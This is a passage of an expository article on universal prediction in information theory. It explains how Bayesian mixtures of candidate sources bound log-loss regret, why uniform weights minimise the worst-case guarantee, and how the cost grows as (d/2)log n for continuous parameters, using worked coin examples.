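# Mixtures of a parametric family as universal predictors, and why uniform weights are enough

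## What does it mean to predict well without knowing the true distribution?

Universal prediction is the problem of forecasting a sequence of outcomes nearly as well as someone who knows the probability distribution behind it. It belongs to information theory and statistics and has close ties to data compression, because anyone who can forecast a text well can also store it in few bits. The usual solution is to choose a family of candidate distributions, give each one a weight, and forecast as if the weighted average were the true distribution. Very often the weights are equal. Equal weights look like a claim that every candidate is equally likely to be right, which few people who use them would defend. Whether the method needs that claim depends on what "nearly as well" means.

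### The prediction game

A learner sees outcomes $z_1, z_2, \dots, z_n$ one at a time, such as coin tosses, the letters of a text or a record of wet and dry days. In round $t$, having seen $z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}$, the learner makes a forecast, then sees $z_t$ and incurs a loss that depends on the forecast and the outcome.

A *source* is a probability distribution that generates the whole sequence, and $P$ is the true one. The learner does not know $P$, but $P$ stays fixed and does not react to the forecasts. In *Online Prediction of Stochastic Sequences with High Probability Regret Bounds* (Frey, Manton and Zhu, 2026), nature draws the entire sequence from $P$ before the first round and then reveals it entry by entry. This assumption excludes cases like a public forecast of a bank run, which may help cause the run. But the entries need not be independent or follow the same distribution, so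 tomorrow's weather may depend on today's.

The forecast could be a single guess, but a probability for each possible outcome carries more information. Merhav and Feder (1998), in *Universal Prediction*, the standard survey of the field, give the example of a weather forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain instead of committing to rain or no rain. To score such a forecast, information theorists mostly use *log loss*: minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the outcome that occurred. The unit is the bit. An outcome with forecast probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, one with probability 1/4 costs 2 bits, and one with probability 1 costs nothing. If the learner gave the outcome probability 0, the loss is infinite, and no later success can make up for it. (Squared error and a plain count of mistakes are other possible losses, and they need a separate argument.)

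### Even a perfect forecaster pays

Take a coin that lands heads three times in four, and suppose the learner knows this. The best forecast for heads is then 3/4. When heads comes up it costs $\log_2(4/3) \approx 0.415$ bits, and when tails comes up it costs 2 bits. The average is $0.75 \times 0.415 + 0.25 \times 2 \approx 0.811$ bits per toss. This number is the *entropy* of the coin, the loss that remains when the forecaster knows everything except the outcomes themselves. Other forecasts do worse on the same coin:

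| Forecast probability of heads | Expected loss per toss (bits) | Excess over the best (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4 (the truth) | 0.811 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1.000 | 0.189 |
| 0.95 | 1.136 | 0.325 |
| 1/4 | 1.604 | 0.792 |

The learner who forecasts 0.95 is right that heads is more common, but still incurs more loss than the learner who always forecasts 1/2, because log loss heavily penalizes overconfidence.

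Over a thousand tosses of the biased coin, a forecaster who knows the true probabilities has an expected total loss of about 811 bits. With a fair coin, the same forecaster would lose 1,000 bits and be no less skilful. Total loss therefore depends on both the difficulty of the source and the quality of the forecasts. *Regret* measures the quality of the forecasts by taking the learner's total loss minus that of a comparison predictor, which by default is the one that knows $P$. This predictor knows the distribution but not the outcomes, so the learner can beat it on some runs. If the biased coin gives one head and one tail, a forecaster who says 1/2 each time loses 2 bits and the informed one loses 2.415, so the regret is negative. The expected regret under $P$, however, is never negative.

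### Many forecasts, one distribution

Log loss has a convenient property that the rest of the theory leans on. Write $z^t$ for the first $t$ outcomes and $Q(z_t \mid z^{t-1})$ for the probability that the learner gives to $z_t$ after seeing the earlier ones. Multiply these probabilities together and the result is a probability for the whole sequence:

$$Q(z^n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} Q(z_t \mid z^{t-1}).$$

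This is the chain rule of probability. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the learner's total log loss is $-\log_2 Q(z^n)$.

For a coin of unknown bias, Laplace's rule of succession forecasts heads with probability $(r+1)/(m+2)$ after $r$ heads in $m$ tosses. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, multiplies the forecasts for heads, tails, heads, heads: $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac24 \cdot \tfrac35 = \tfrac1{20}$. The total loss is $\log_2 20 \approx 4.32$ bits. Someone who knew that the coin had a $3/4$ chance of landing heads would have given the run probability $27/256$, for a loss of about 3.25 bits. Laplace's rule therefore has a regret of roughly 1.08 bits on these four tosses.

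The chain rule also works backwards. Start from any distribution $Q$ over sequences of length $n$, let $Q(z^t)$ be the total probability of all sequences that begin with $z^t$, and define the forecast in round $t$ as $Q(z^t)/Q(z^{t-1})$. These forecasts are positive and add up to one, as long as the past had positive probability under $Q$. A learner who improvises from round to round has thus settled on one distribution over whole sequences, whether or not they think of it that way, and a learner who picks such a distribution at the start has settled every forecast. Designing a predictor means choosing $Q$. (If the game has no fixed end, the distributions for different lengths must agree with one another, which is an extra condition and not an automatic one.)

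### Divergence, redundancy and universality

With both total losses in this form, the regret on a particular sequence is a single logarithm, $\log_2 \frac{P(z^n)}{Q(z^n)}$. Average it over the sequences that $P$ generates:

$$D(P\|Q) = \sum_{z^n} P(z^n) \log_2 \frac{P(z^n)}{Q(z^n)}.$$

This is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of $Q$ from $P$, or simply the divergence. It equals the expected total excess log loss of a learner who forecasts with $Q$ when the true distribution is $P$. The last column of the coin table lists divergences for a single toss.

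The divergence is never negative, and the proof takes one line. Since $\log_2 x \le (x-1)/\ln 2$ for every positive $x$,

$$-D(P\|Q) = \sum P \log_2 \frac{Q}{P} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\ln 2} \sum (Q - P) \;\le\; 0,$$

where the sums run over the sequences that $P$ can generate. Equality needs $Q = P$. Hence nobody can improve, on average, on forecasting with the true distribution. Merhav and Feder point out that only very specific loss functions have this property. It means that log loss gives a learner no reason to shade a forecast up or down from what they think the probabilities are.

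The divergence for the whole sequence is the sum, over rounds $t$, of the expected divergence between the true conditional distribution of $z_t$ and the learner's forecast of it. If this sum stays below some bound $K$ for all $n$, its terms average at most $K/n$. Since every term is nonnegative, the learner's forecasts must then be close to the true probabilities in most rounds of a long run.

Suppose the learner does not know $P$ but has a *family* of candidate sources $P_\theta$, indexed by a parameter $\theta$. For coins, $\theta$ is the probability of heads. A predictor $Q$ is *universal* for the family if it does not depend on which member is true and its expected regret per round, $\frac1n D(P_\theta\|Q)$, tends to zero as $n$ grows for every $\theta$. A stronger version also requires the worst member's expected regret per round to tend to zero, so that a single bound on the rate of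 convergence holds for the whole family.

The definition is demanding because a forecast that suits one member of the family can do badly on another. If the learner always forecasts heads with probability 3/4, the regret is zero on the coin with that bias, but 0.792 bits per toss on the coin with heads probability 1/4, no matter how many tosses there are. Always forecasting 1/2 gives a regret of 0.189 bits per toss on both coins. Neither forecast is universal. The learner needs a single $Q$ whose divergence from each candidate grows more slowly than $n$, even though the candidates may be very far from each other.

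### Prediction and compression

Data compression gives these quantities a concrete meaning. A code turns each sequence into a string of binary digits, and a good code gives shorter strings to likelier sequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Universal compression* list several standard ways to turn any distribution $Q$ into a code that uses at most $\log_2 \frac{1}{Q(z^n)}$ bits on $z^n$, plus a constant. In one of them, arithmetic coding, each sequence is assigned an interval of width $Q(z^n)$ between 0 and 1, and the encoder sends just enough digits to identify a smaller interval inside it. The encoder narrows the interval with each new symbol, so at each step it needs only the forecast for the next symbol. In the other direction, if no codeword is the beginning of another, a code with lengths $\ell(z^n)$ defines a distribution $2^{-\ell(z^n)}$, though the probabilities sum to less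 than 1 if some codewords are unused. Log loss is thus code length, and $D(P\|Q)$ is the expected number of extra bits when a code is designed for $Q$ but the data come from $P$. Coding theorists call this excess the *redundancy*, a term also used for expected regret under log loss over $n$ rounds. Bondaschi and Gastpar (2026), in *Batch Universal Prediction via Conditional Additive Smoothing*, call prediction and compression "essentially mathematically equivalent", and results about one carry over to the other.

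### From Laplace to universal coding

Laplace approached the problem through inference. Stigler (1986), in *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*, describes that memoir as the first widely read presentation of inverse probability, or reasoning from observed events back to the probabilities that produced them. (Thomas Bayes got there earlier, but his essay appeared only after his death and had little direct influence.) In a later popular work, *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace (1902, English translation) supposes that an unknown probability may equal "any value from zero to unity" and derives the rule that an event which has happened $m$ times running will happen again with probability $(m+1)/(m+2)$. After five thousand years of recorded sunrises, or 1,826,213 days, the rule gives odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun will rise tomorrow. The passage has attracted much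 ridicule, which is somewhat unfair because the rule covers only what follows from the repetition itself, and Laplace immediately added that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what regulates the days and seasons.

The link with information came much later. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon asked people to guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, giving them the correct letter after each wrong guess. In one run the subject guessed 89 of 129 letters and spaces correctly. Shannon observed that the correctly guessed letters could be replaced by dashes without losing information, at least in principle, because a mathematically identical twin of the subject would make the same guesses and could restore the text. A better predictor therefore allows a shorter message. Nobody knows the true distribution of English, so Shannon used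 speakers' implicit knowledge of the language instead. From their guesses he estimated that a reader who has seen the previous 100 letters has between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of uncertainty about the next one, compared with 4.76 bits if all 27 symbols were equally likely. The sample was small, and Shannon said the sampling error was considerable.

A practical code, however, needs an algorithm instead of a human subject, and it has to work on sources its designer has never seen. Merhav and Feder date the theory of such universal codes to the work of Fitingof and Davisson. Fitingof's scheme bases the code length of a sequence on the number of ways to rearrange its symbols, without using probabilities. For heads, tails, heads, heads, an encoder in this spirit could send the number of heads (one of five possibilities) and then the position of the tail (one of four), using $\log_2 5 + \log_2 4 \approx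 4.32$ bits. This is exactly the loss of Laplace's rule on the same sequence. In 1973, Davisson gave the subject the form it still has, with a class of possible sources and a measure of the extra bits that a single code uses on them. The 1998 survey by Merhav and Feder extended the coding results to prediction in general, and Frey and colleagues credit it with the exact version of the problem set out above, in which a random source generates the data. The survey also covers arbitrary fixed sequences with no source behind them, where the learner has to compete with the best of a limited set of predictors.

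### The puzzle of the weights

Critics of Laplace's rule attacked his assumption that every value from zero to one is equally possible. Zabell calls this appeal to indifference the "Achilles's heel" of the rule and traces the attacks on it through George Boole and Johannes von Kries in the nineteenth century. One difficulty is that equal treatment depends on the choice of parameter. One may as well be indifferent about $\theta^{10}$ as about $\theta$, an example given in the MIT notes. But if $\theta^{10}$ is uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that $\theta$ lies below one half is 1 in 1,024, whereas a uniform $\theta$ makes it 1 in 2, and ignorance alone cannot justify both. The uniform distribution is hard to defend as a statement of belief about how coins get their biases.

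People who build universal predictors routinely average the sources $P_\theta$ with weights $w(\theta)$ and use the result as $Q$. Frey and colleagues write that $w$ need not represent prior knowledge accurately, that the guarantees require little more than $w$ covering the true source, and that a uniform $w$ is common in practice. If that is right, the weights serve some purpose other than describing how likely each source is. Why can they be uniform when nobody believes the true source was drawn uniformly from the family?

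## How does averaging candidate models give a predictor, and why does it lose so little?

A universal predictor is a single distribution $Q$ over sequences, and the simplest way to get one from a family of sources is to average them. Give each source $P_\theta$ a weight $w(\theta)$, where the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, and set

$$Q(z^n) = \sum_\theta w(\theta)\, P_\theta(z^n).$$

This $Q$ is the *mixture* of the family. (If $\theta$ varies continuously, an integral replaces the sum.)

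Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and write 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Under these three models, the sequence 1, 1, 0, 1 has probability $0.2^3 \times 0.8 = 0.0064$, $0.5^4 = 0.0625$ and $0.8^3 \times 0.2 = 0.1024$. If each model has weight one third, the sequence's probability under the mixture is the average of these numbers, 0.0571.

As with any distribution over sequences, the forecast in each round is a ratio of two joint probabilities:

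$$Q(z_t \mid z^{t-1}) = \frac{Q(z^t)}{Q(z^{t-1})} = \frac{\sum_\theta w(\theta) P_\theta(z^t)}{\sum_\theta w(\theta) P_\theta(z^{t-1})}.$$

The weights are the same for every $n$, so the mixtures for different lengths are consistent with one another, and the learner does not need to know in advance when the game will end.

### Weights that follow the data

The ratio hides what the predictor does from round to round. To see it, split each $P_\theta(z^t)$ in the numerator into $P_\theta(z^{t-1})\,P_\theta(z_t \mid z^{t-1})$. The forecast becomes

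$$Q(z_t \mid z^{t-1}) = \sum_\theta w(\theta \mid z^{t-1})\, P_\theta(z_t \mid z^{t-1}), \qquad w(\theta \mid z^{t-1}) = \frac{w(\theta) P_\theta(z^{t-1})}{Q(z^{t-1})}.$$

So the learner forecasts with an average of the sources' forecasts, using weights that change as data come in. Here $w(\theta)$ is the prior weight, $w(\theta \mid z^{t-1})$ is the posterior weight, and the second formula is Bayes' rule. In practice, the learner keeps one weight per source. After each outcome, it multiplies each weight by the probability that source gave to the outcome, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

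Here is the procedure on the three coins, starting from equal weights:

| Toss | Weights of the 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 coins before the toss | Forecast of heads | Outcome | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.50 | heads | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.13, 0.33, 0.53 | 0.62 | heads | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.04, 0.27, 0.69 | 0.69 | tails | 1.71 |
| 4 | 0.11, 0.44, 0.45 | 0.60 | heads | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.04, 0.36, 0.60 | 0.67 | | |

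The losses add up to $-\log_2 0.0571 \approx 4.13$ bits, as they must. Someone who knew the coin was the 0.8 one would have lost 3.29 bits, so the regret is about 0.84 bits.

Under log loss, a source that has lost $L$ bits has assigned the data probability $2^{-L}$. Its posterior weight is therefore proportional to $w(\theta)\,2^{-L}$, and each additional bit of loss halves its weight relative to the others. Merhav and Feder call this exponential weighting, and it explains why bad candidates do so little harm. If the true coin is the 0.8 coin, the 0.2 coin loses 1.2 more bits per toss on average than the 0.8 coin, so its share of the forecast soon becomes negligible.

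The mixture $Q$ differs from a simpler method that is easily confused with it, averaging the sources' forecasts with weights that never change. On the three coins, equal fixed weights give the forecast $(0.2 + 0.5 + 0.8)/3 = 0.5$ on every toss, whatever the earlier tosses were. If the coin is the 0.8 one, the expected regret is therefore 0.278 bits on every toss. *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2008) calls the fixed-weight version an elementwise mixture. It can be useful when no single candidate is good, since a blend of forecasts may then do better than every one of them. But on any sequence at least one source does at least as well as $Q$, because $Q$ is an average of the probabilities $P_\theta(z^n)$, and an average never exceeds its largest member.

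### Why not just use the best estimate so far?

A more obvious way to predict with a family is the *plug-in* approach, which estimates $\theta$ from the past and forecasts as if the estimate were the truth. *Prequential Plug-In Codes that Achieve Optimal Redundancy Rates* (2010) credits it to Jorma Rissanen and Philip Dawid, who arrived at it independently. The usual estimate is the maximum-likelihood one, the $\theta$ under which the data seen so far were most probable. For a coin whose heads probability can be anything between 0 and 1, that is the proportion of heads so far.

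Predicting with the proportion of heads so far fails on the third toss of the sequence 1, 1, 0, 1. After two heads the proportion is 1, so the learner gives tails probability zero, and when tails comes up the loss is infinite. Grünwald and de Rooij (2018), in *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes*, fix the estimate by adding imaginary outcomes to the data before the first round. For coins, adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail gives Laplace's rule, which is also the forecast of a mixture of all coins with uniform weights.

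Plug-in forecasts generally differ from the mixture's. A plug-in forecast always comes from one member of the family, while the mixture's forecast of 0.67 in the table belongs to none of the three coins. After 1, 1, 0, the 0.8 coin has a likelihood of 0.128, barely ahead of the fair coin's 0.125. A learner who plugs in the coin with the highest likelihood forecasts 0.8, while the mixture forecasts 0.60. The plug-in forecast did better on this run because heads came next. If tails had come instead, its loss would have been 2.32 bits, compared with 1.33 for the mixture.

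A learner that predicts with whichever model has fit best so far can keep falling further behind the best single model. Suppose there are two coins, with heads probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, and the learner uses 0.8 whenever they are tied. Let the outcomes alternate, starting with tails. The learner predicts with 0.8 and sees tails, which puts the 0.2 coin in the lead. It switches to 0.2 and sees heads, which restores the tie. The learner therefore loses 2.32 bits on every toss. Each coin on its own loses 2.32 bits on half the tosses and 0.32 on the other half, so the learner falls behind by an average of one bit per toss. The mixture with equal weights is never more than 0.68 bits behind the better coin on this sequence.

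Neither coin would be likely to generate such a sequence for long, and the plug-in approach does better on data that a member of the family generated. If the family is smooth enough, the redundancy of the maximum-likelihood version grows at the same rate as the mixture's, and *Prequential Plug-In Codes* notes that this version is often easier to calculate. Merhav and Feder still regard the approach as a heuristic without a deep general justification. In one of their examples, the data come from a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that the average of the observations never settles on one value. A learner who uses that average to estimate the curve's centre does not converge to the right forecasts.

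### The inequality behind the method

The mixture's guarantee takes one line to prove. Every term in the sum $\sum_\theta w(\theta)P_\theta(z^n)$ is nonnegative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term:

$$Q(z^n) \ge w(\theta)\,P_\theta(z^n) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \log_2\frac{P_\theta(z^n)}{Q(z^n)} \le \log_2\frac{1}{w(\theta)}.$$

The left side of the second inequality is the regret against $\theta$. It is at most $\log_2 \frac{1}{w(\theta)}$ for every source in the family and every sequence of any length. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) states this as an optimality theorem, with the same proof. With uniform weights over $M$ sources, the bound is $\log_2 M$, or 1.58 bits for the three coins.

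The bound does not grow with $n$. Over a thousand tosses of the 0.8 coin, a forecaster who knows the coin expects to lose about 722 bits, and the mixture at most 1.58 more. A forecaster who always assumed a fair coin would lose 1,000. Averaging the inequality over sequences from $P_\theta$ gives $D(P_\theta\|Q) \le \log_2\frac{1}{w(\theta)}$, the form of the bound that Frey and colleagues attribute to Marcus Hutter. Because the total divergence is bounded, the number of rounds with bad forecasts is limited too. With three equally weighted coins, the expected divergence between the true probabilities and the forecast can reach 0.1 bits in at most fifteen rounds, however many rounds there are.

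Where does the loss come from? Rearranging the formula for the posterior weight gives an exact answer:

$$\log_2\frac{P_\theta(z^n)}{Q(z^n)} = \log_2\frac{w(\theta \mid z^n)}{w(\theta)}.$$

The regret against a source is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which its weight has changed. In the table, the weight of the 0.8 coin rises from 0.333 to 0.598, a factor of 1.79, and $\log_2 1.79 \approx 0.84$, the regret found earlier. The weight of the 0.2 coin falls to 0.037, so the regret against that coin is negative, about $-3.2$ bits. A weight cannot exceed 1, so one that starts at one third can at most triple, and the regret is at most $\log_2 3$ bits. The learner reaches this limit only when the data leave no doubt about the source, and from then on its forecasts are nearly the same as those of someone who knows the source.

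### What the proof needs from the weights

The proof needs $w(\theta)$ to be positive and the weights to add up to 1. (A total below 1 also works, but the guarantee is then weaker than it could be.) The learner chooses the weights before seeing the data, and the inequality holds for any choice that meets these conditions. The proof doesn't require $w(\theta)$ to be the probability that $\theta$ is the true source.

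Suppose the learner thinks 0.8 coins are very rare and gives the 0.8 model a weight of 1/100. If the coin turns out to be a 0.8 coin, the bound is 6.6 bits instead of 1.58, so the wrong opinion adds about five bits to the total loss over a million tosses. Halving a weight adds at most one bit.

A source that starts with zero weight, however, stays at zero no matter how much data arrives. If the learner leaves out the 0.8 coin and mixes only the other two, its forecasts converge to the fair coin's, and its regret then grows by about 0.278 bits per toss.

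On data from any source, the mixture's expected loss is at most that of any one component plus $\log_2\frac{1}{w}$, where $w$ is that component's initial weight. Ryabko (2019), in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, notes that the posterior weights play no role in this bound. Ryabko also contrasts it with the usual Bayesian result, which holds with prior probability 1, that is, for all sources except a set with prior probability 0. The mixture bound holds for every source on the list, so no one has to rely on the prior to decide which exceptions matter.

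*A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* points out that someone who uses a code need not assume that the data come from the corresponding distribution, and may even think that no such distribution exists. Likewise, the components of the mixture need not be theories of how the data arise. Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth (1998), in *Sequential Prediction of Individual Sequences Under General Loss Functions*, call them experts and allow each one to be any forecasting strategy, including one that uses the other experts' forecasts. *Precise Regret Bounds for Log-loss via a Truncated Bayesian Algorithm* (2022) covers forecasts that use outside information revealed before each round, such as today's air pressure when predicting tomorrow's rain. For a finite number $M$ of candidates, the bound is again $\log M$.

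### Why uniform weights are a natural choice

If the weights need not reflect the learner's beliefs, the learner can choose them to make the worst-case guarantee as good as possible. A source with a smaller weight has a weaker guarantee, and raising one weight means lowering another. Among $M$ weights that add up to 1, at least one is no larger than $1/M$, so the largest of the bounds $\log_2\frac{1}{w(\theta)}$ is at least $\log_2 M$. Only uniform weights achieve this minimum. They give every source the same guarantee, so choosing them is sensible even for a learner who is sure that some sources are less likely than others.

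In compression, $\log_2 M$ is also the number of bits needed to name one of the $M$ sources. The sender can look at the whole sequence, find the source that gives it the shortest code, name that source in $\log_2 M$ bits, and then send the sequence in its code. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives an example with nine coins whose heads probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 0.9. For 1, 1, 0, 1 the best of the nine is the 0.7 coin, and the message takes $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits to name the coin and 3.28 for the tosses, or 6.45 in total. The uniform mixture of the nine coins needs 4.19 bits. The mixture is never worse than the two-part message, because the sum that defines its probability includes the best source's term and adds all the others to it.

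The regret of the mixture here is only 0.91 bits, far below the bound of 3.17 bits and barely above the 0.84 bits it had with three coins, although the list is three times as long. Four tosses are too few to distinguish a 0.7 coin from a 0.6 or 0.8 coin, so these neighbours give the data similar probabilities, and together they raise the average. The regret depends on how many sources the data can distinguish, and the length of the list only sets the upper limit. If all the sources on a list are identical, the regret is zero.

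For the same reason, uniform weights minimise the worst *guarantee*, but not necessarily the worst regret. Suppose someone lists the fair coin twice by mistake, next to the 0.8 coin. Uniform weights on the three entries give the fair coin a combined weight of 2/3 and a bound of 0.58 bits, but leave the 0.8 coin with a bound of 1.58 bits. A weight of 1/2 for the 0.8 coin and 1/4 for each copy of the fair coin would make both bounds 1 bit, which lowers the worst bound.

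A mixture can predict well even when its sources are far apart. In one of Merhav and Feder's examples, one source produces only ones and the other only zeros. Each has infinite divergence from the other, because a learner who gives the wrong one probability 1 has an infinite loss on the first outcome. The mixture with equal weights gives the first outcome probability 1/2 and then predicts the rest of the sequence with certainty, so it loses only one bit in total, whichever source is the true one.

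### Nobody can do much better when the sources are easy to tell apart

Every predictor must do worse than the best of the three coins on some sequences. To match the best coin on a single toss, whatever the result, a predictor would have to give probability 0.8 to heads and 0.8 to tails, which add up to 1.6. This sum grows with the length of the sequence, until any predictor must lose nearly $\log_2 M$ bits to the best coin on some sequence.

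Suppose that after $n$ rounds there is a test that identifies the true source with an error probability of at most $\varepsilon$, whichever of the $M$ sources it is. The test sorts all possible sequences into $M$ groups, one for each source it might name. Any predictor $Q$ has a total probability of 1 to divide among the groups, so at least one of them gets $1/M$ or less. Call the source of that group $\theta$. Under $P_\theta$ the same group has probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, because the test usually names $\theta$ correctly. Now ask only whether the sequence is in the group or not. Ignoring the other details can only lower a divergence, and what remains gives

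$$D(P_\theta\|Q) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\log_2 M - h(\varepsilon),$$

where $h(\varepsilon)$ is the entropy of a coin with heads probability $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ is at most one half. A hundred tosses are more than enough to tell the three coins apart with an error rate below 1%. At that error rate the right-hand side is about 1.49 bits, compared with the mixture's upper bound of 1.58. Every predictor, however ingenious, has an expected regret of at least 1.49 bits on one of the coins, and the most that a better design could save is less than a tenth of a bit.

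Haussler and colleagues prove a similar result for arbitrary sequences, with regret measured against the best expert in hindsight. When the numbers of experts and rounds are both large, there are sets of experts for which no algorithm can keep its worst-case regret much below the logarithm of the number of experts, even if it knows all their forecasts in advance. The mixture's bound is therefore close to optimal for finite lists in general, though it may be possible to improve on it for a particular list of similar sources.

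### Lists that never end

The argument for uniform weights fails when the list of sources is infinite. A countably infinite list, one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, has no uniform distribution, because equal positive weights add up to infinity and zero weights add up to zero. The weights therefore have to decline, but the same bound still holds because the sum is at least as large as each of its terms.

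A convenient choice is $w(k) = \frac{1}{k(k+1)}$. These weights add up to 1, since $\frac{1}{k(k+1)} = \frac1k - \frac1{k+1}$ and everything but the first 1 cancels. The regret against source $k$ is then at most $\log_2 k + \log_2(k+1)$, or roughly $2\log_2 k$ bits. No choice of weights can lower this bound to $\log_2 k$ plus a constant for every $k$, as if the list had ended at $k$, because the weights would have to be at least a constant multiple of $1/k$, and $1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots$ is infinite.

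But one can get closer to it by using uniform weights in blocks. Put source 1 in the first block, sources 2 and 3 in the second, 4 to 7 in the third, and so on, doubling the size each time. Give block $j$ a total weight of $\frac{1}{j(j+1)}$ and divide it equally among the $2^{j-1}$ sources inside. The cost is then $j - 1 + \log_2 j(j+1)$ bits, which is about $\log_2 k$ plus a term that grows far more slowly. The two schemes compare as follows:

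| Position on the list | Most that the source can cost with $w(k) = 1/(k(k+1))$ (bits) | Most that it can cost with uniform blocks (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 6.8 | 7.3 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 | 15.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 39.9 | 27.7 |

Even against the millionth source, the mixture loses at most 40 bits over the whole game. If that source has a few hundredths of a bit of redundancy per round, the redundancy makes up for the loss in about a thousand rounds.

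The guarantee is weaker than for a finite list because each source has its own constant, and no single constant covers them all. The further down the list the true source is, the longer the learner may have to wait before the regret per round becomes small. Sometimes this is unavoidable. For example, take all the infinite sequences of zeros and ones that contain only zeros from some point on, and treat each as a source that produces it with certainty. There are countably many of them, and every possible string of $n$ first outcomes is produced by at least one. Any predictor gives at least one of these $2^n$ strings a probability of $2^{-n}$ or less, so it has a regret of at least $n$ bits against a source that produces that string. The mixture is still universal for this family, but no predictor can be universal for it with one rate for all members.

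Sterkenburg gives a theorem that if the true source is anywhere on the list, then with probability 1 under that source the mixture's forecasts converge to the true probabilities, for any choice of positive weights. The list can even include every source that a computer program can calculate, since there are only countably many of them.

The order of the list now matters, so even a learner with no preference among the sources has to favour some of them. For coins, we could list the heads probabilities that are fractions in order of denominator: 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4 and so on. The 3/4 coin is fifth, so with the weights $\frac{1}{k(k+1)}$ the mixture loses at most $\log_2 30 \approx 4.9$ bits on it. In a different order the bound might be 10 or 20 bits. A coin with heads probability $1/\sqrt2$ is not on the list, so the inequality gives no fixed bound on the loss for this coin. Yet Ryabko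 notes that a mixture of this kind predicts every coin, even those whose heads probability is not a fraction.

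## What does it cost when the unknown parameter is continuous?

The $\log_2 M$ guarantee for a finite list gets weaker as the list grows, even when the extra sources hardly change the forecasts. For a million coins with evenly spaced heads probabilities it allows a regret of 20 bits, though on the tosses 1, 1, 0, 1 the mixture loses only 1.08 bits more than the best coin. If the heads probability can be any number from 0 to 1, the weights become a density $w(\theta)$ and the mixture becomes an integral:

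$$Q(z^n) = \int w(\theta)\,P_\theta(z^n)\,d\theta.$$

When the parameter is continuous, each single $\theta$ has weight zero. The logarithm of one over that weight is infinite, so the inequality that worked for lists gives no useful bound.

### Weighing a region instead of a point

The way out is to count the weight of the true source's neighbours, which forecast almost as well as it does. Let $\theta_0$ be the true parameter, and let $B$ be any region of parameters whose total weight $w(B)$ is positive. Leaving out the sources outside $B$ can only make the integral smaller, so

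$$Q(z^n) \ge \int_B w(\theta)\,P_\theta(z^n)\,d\theta = w(B)\,Q_B(z^n),$$

where $Q_B$ is the mixture of the sources in $B$ alone, with their weights rescaled to a total of 1. Taking logarithms and averaging over sequences from $P_{\theta_0}$ gives

$$D(P_{\theta_0}\|Q) \le \log_2\frac{1}{w(B)} + D(P_{\theta_0}\|Q_B).$$

It remains to bound the loss of $Q_B$. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so $Q_B$ has an expected loss no greater than the average over the sources in $B$, and therefore no greater than that of the worst of them. Suppose also that the rounds are independent and identically distributed. A source that loses $D_1$ extra bits in one round then loses $nD_1$ in $n$ rounds, and

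$$D(P_{\theta_0}\|Q) \le \log_2\frac{1}{w(B)} + n\,\sup_{\theta\in B} D_1(P_{\theta_0}\|P_\theta).$$

The region $B$ appears only in the proof, so the learner never has to pick it. The inequality holds for every region, so we can use whichever one gives the tightest bound. Enlarging a region increases its weight but also brings in worse forecasters.

Suppose the coin is fair, the weights are uniform and there are 1,000 tosses. The region from 0.4 to 0.6 has weight 0.2, which adds only 2.3 bits to the bound. But a learner who forecasts 0.6 on a fair coin loses an extra 0.0294 bits per toss, or 29.4 in total, so the bound is 31.8 bits. Forecasts in the region from 0.499 to 0.501 are nearly perfect, but its weight of 0.002 adds 9.0 bits. A region that extends about 0.016 on either side of 0.5 gives a bound of 5.7 bits, with 5.0 for its weight and 0.7 for its imperfect forecasts.

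To find the best width in general, note that for nearby sources the divergence grows with the square of the distance:

$$D_1(P_{\theta_0}\|P_\theta) \approx \frac{I(\theta_0)}{2\ln 2}\,(\theta-\theta_0)^2 \text{ bits}.$$

The factor $I(\theta_0)$ is the *Fisher information*, which measures how sharply the source's probabilities change with $\theta$. For a coin it is $\frac{1}{\theta(1-\theta)}$, or 4 when the coin is fair and 11.1 when the heads probability is 0.1. If the region extends a distance $r$ on either side of $\theta_0$, its weight is about $2r\,w(\theta_0)$, and the bound is smallest at $r = 1/\sqrt{nI(\theta_0)}$. The best region therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, which is also the accuracy with which $n$ tosses determine $\theta$. Its weight shrinks at the same rate, which adds $\frac12\log_2 n$ bits plus a constant to the bound. The imperfect forecasts add 0.72 bits for any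 $n$.

With $d$ parameters the same thing happens in every direction. Lattimore and Hutter (2014), in *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources*, describe the region as a cube of width $n^{-1/2}$. Its volume is $n^{-d/2}$, so with uniform weights the redundancy is at most

$$\frac d2\log_2 n + \text{constant}.$$

Since this grows far more slowly than $n$, the mixture is universal for the family. The formula also fits the result for lists, where the regret depended on how many sources we could tell apart using the data. After $n$ rounds we can tell apart roughly $\sqrt n$ values of each parameter, and hence about $n^{d/2}$ sources. The logarithm of that number is $\frac d2\log_2 n$.

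Only free parameters count toward the bound. A six-sided die has five, because its probabilities add up to 1. Lattimore and Hutter point out that treating the redundant probability as another parameter would add $\frac12\log n$ to the bound and violate the conditions of their theorem.

### Uniform weights on a coin, worked exactly

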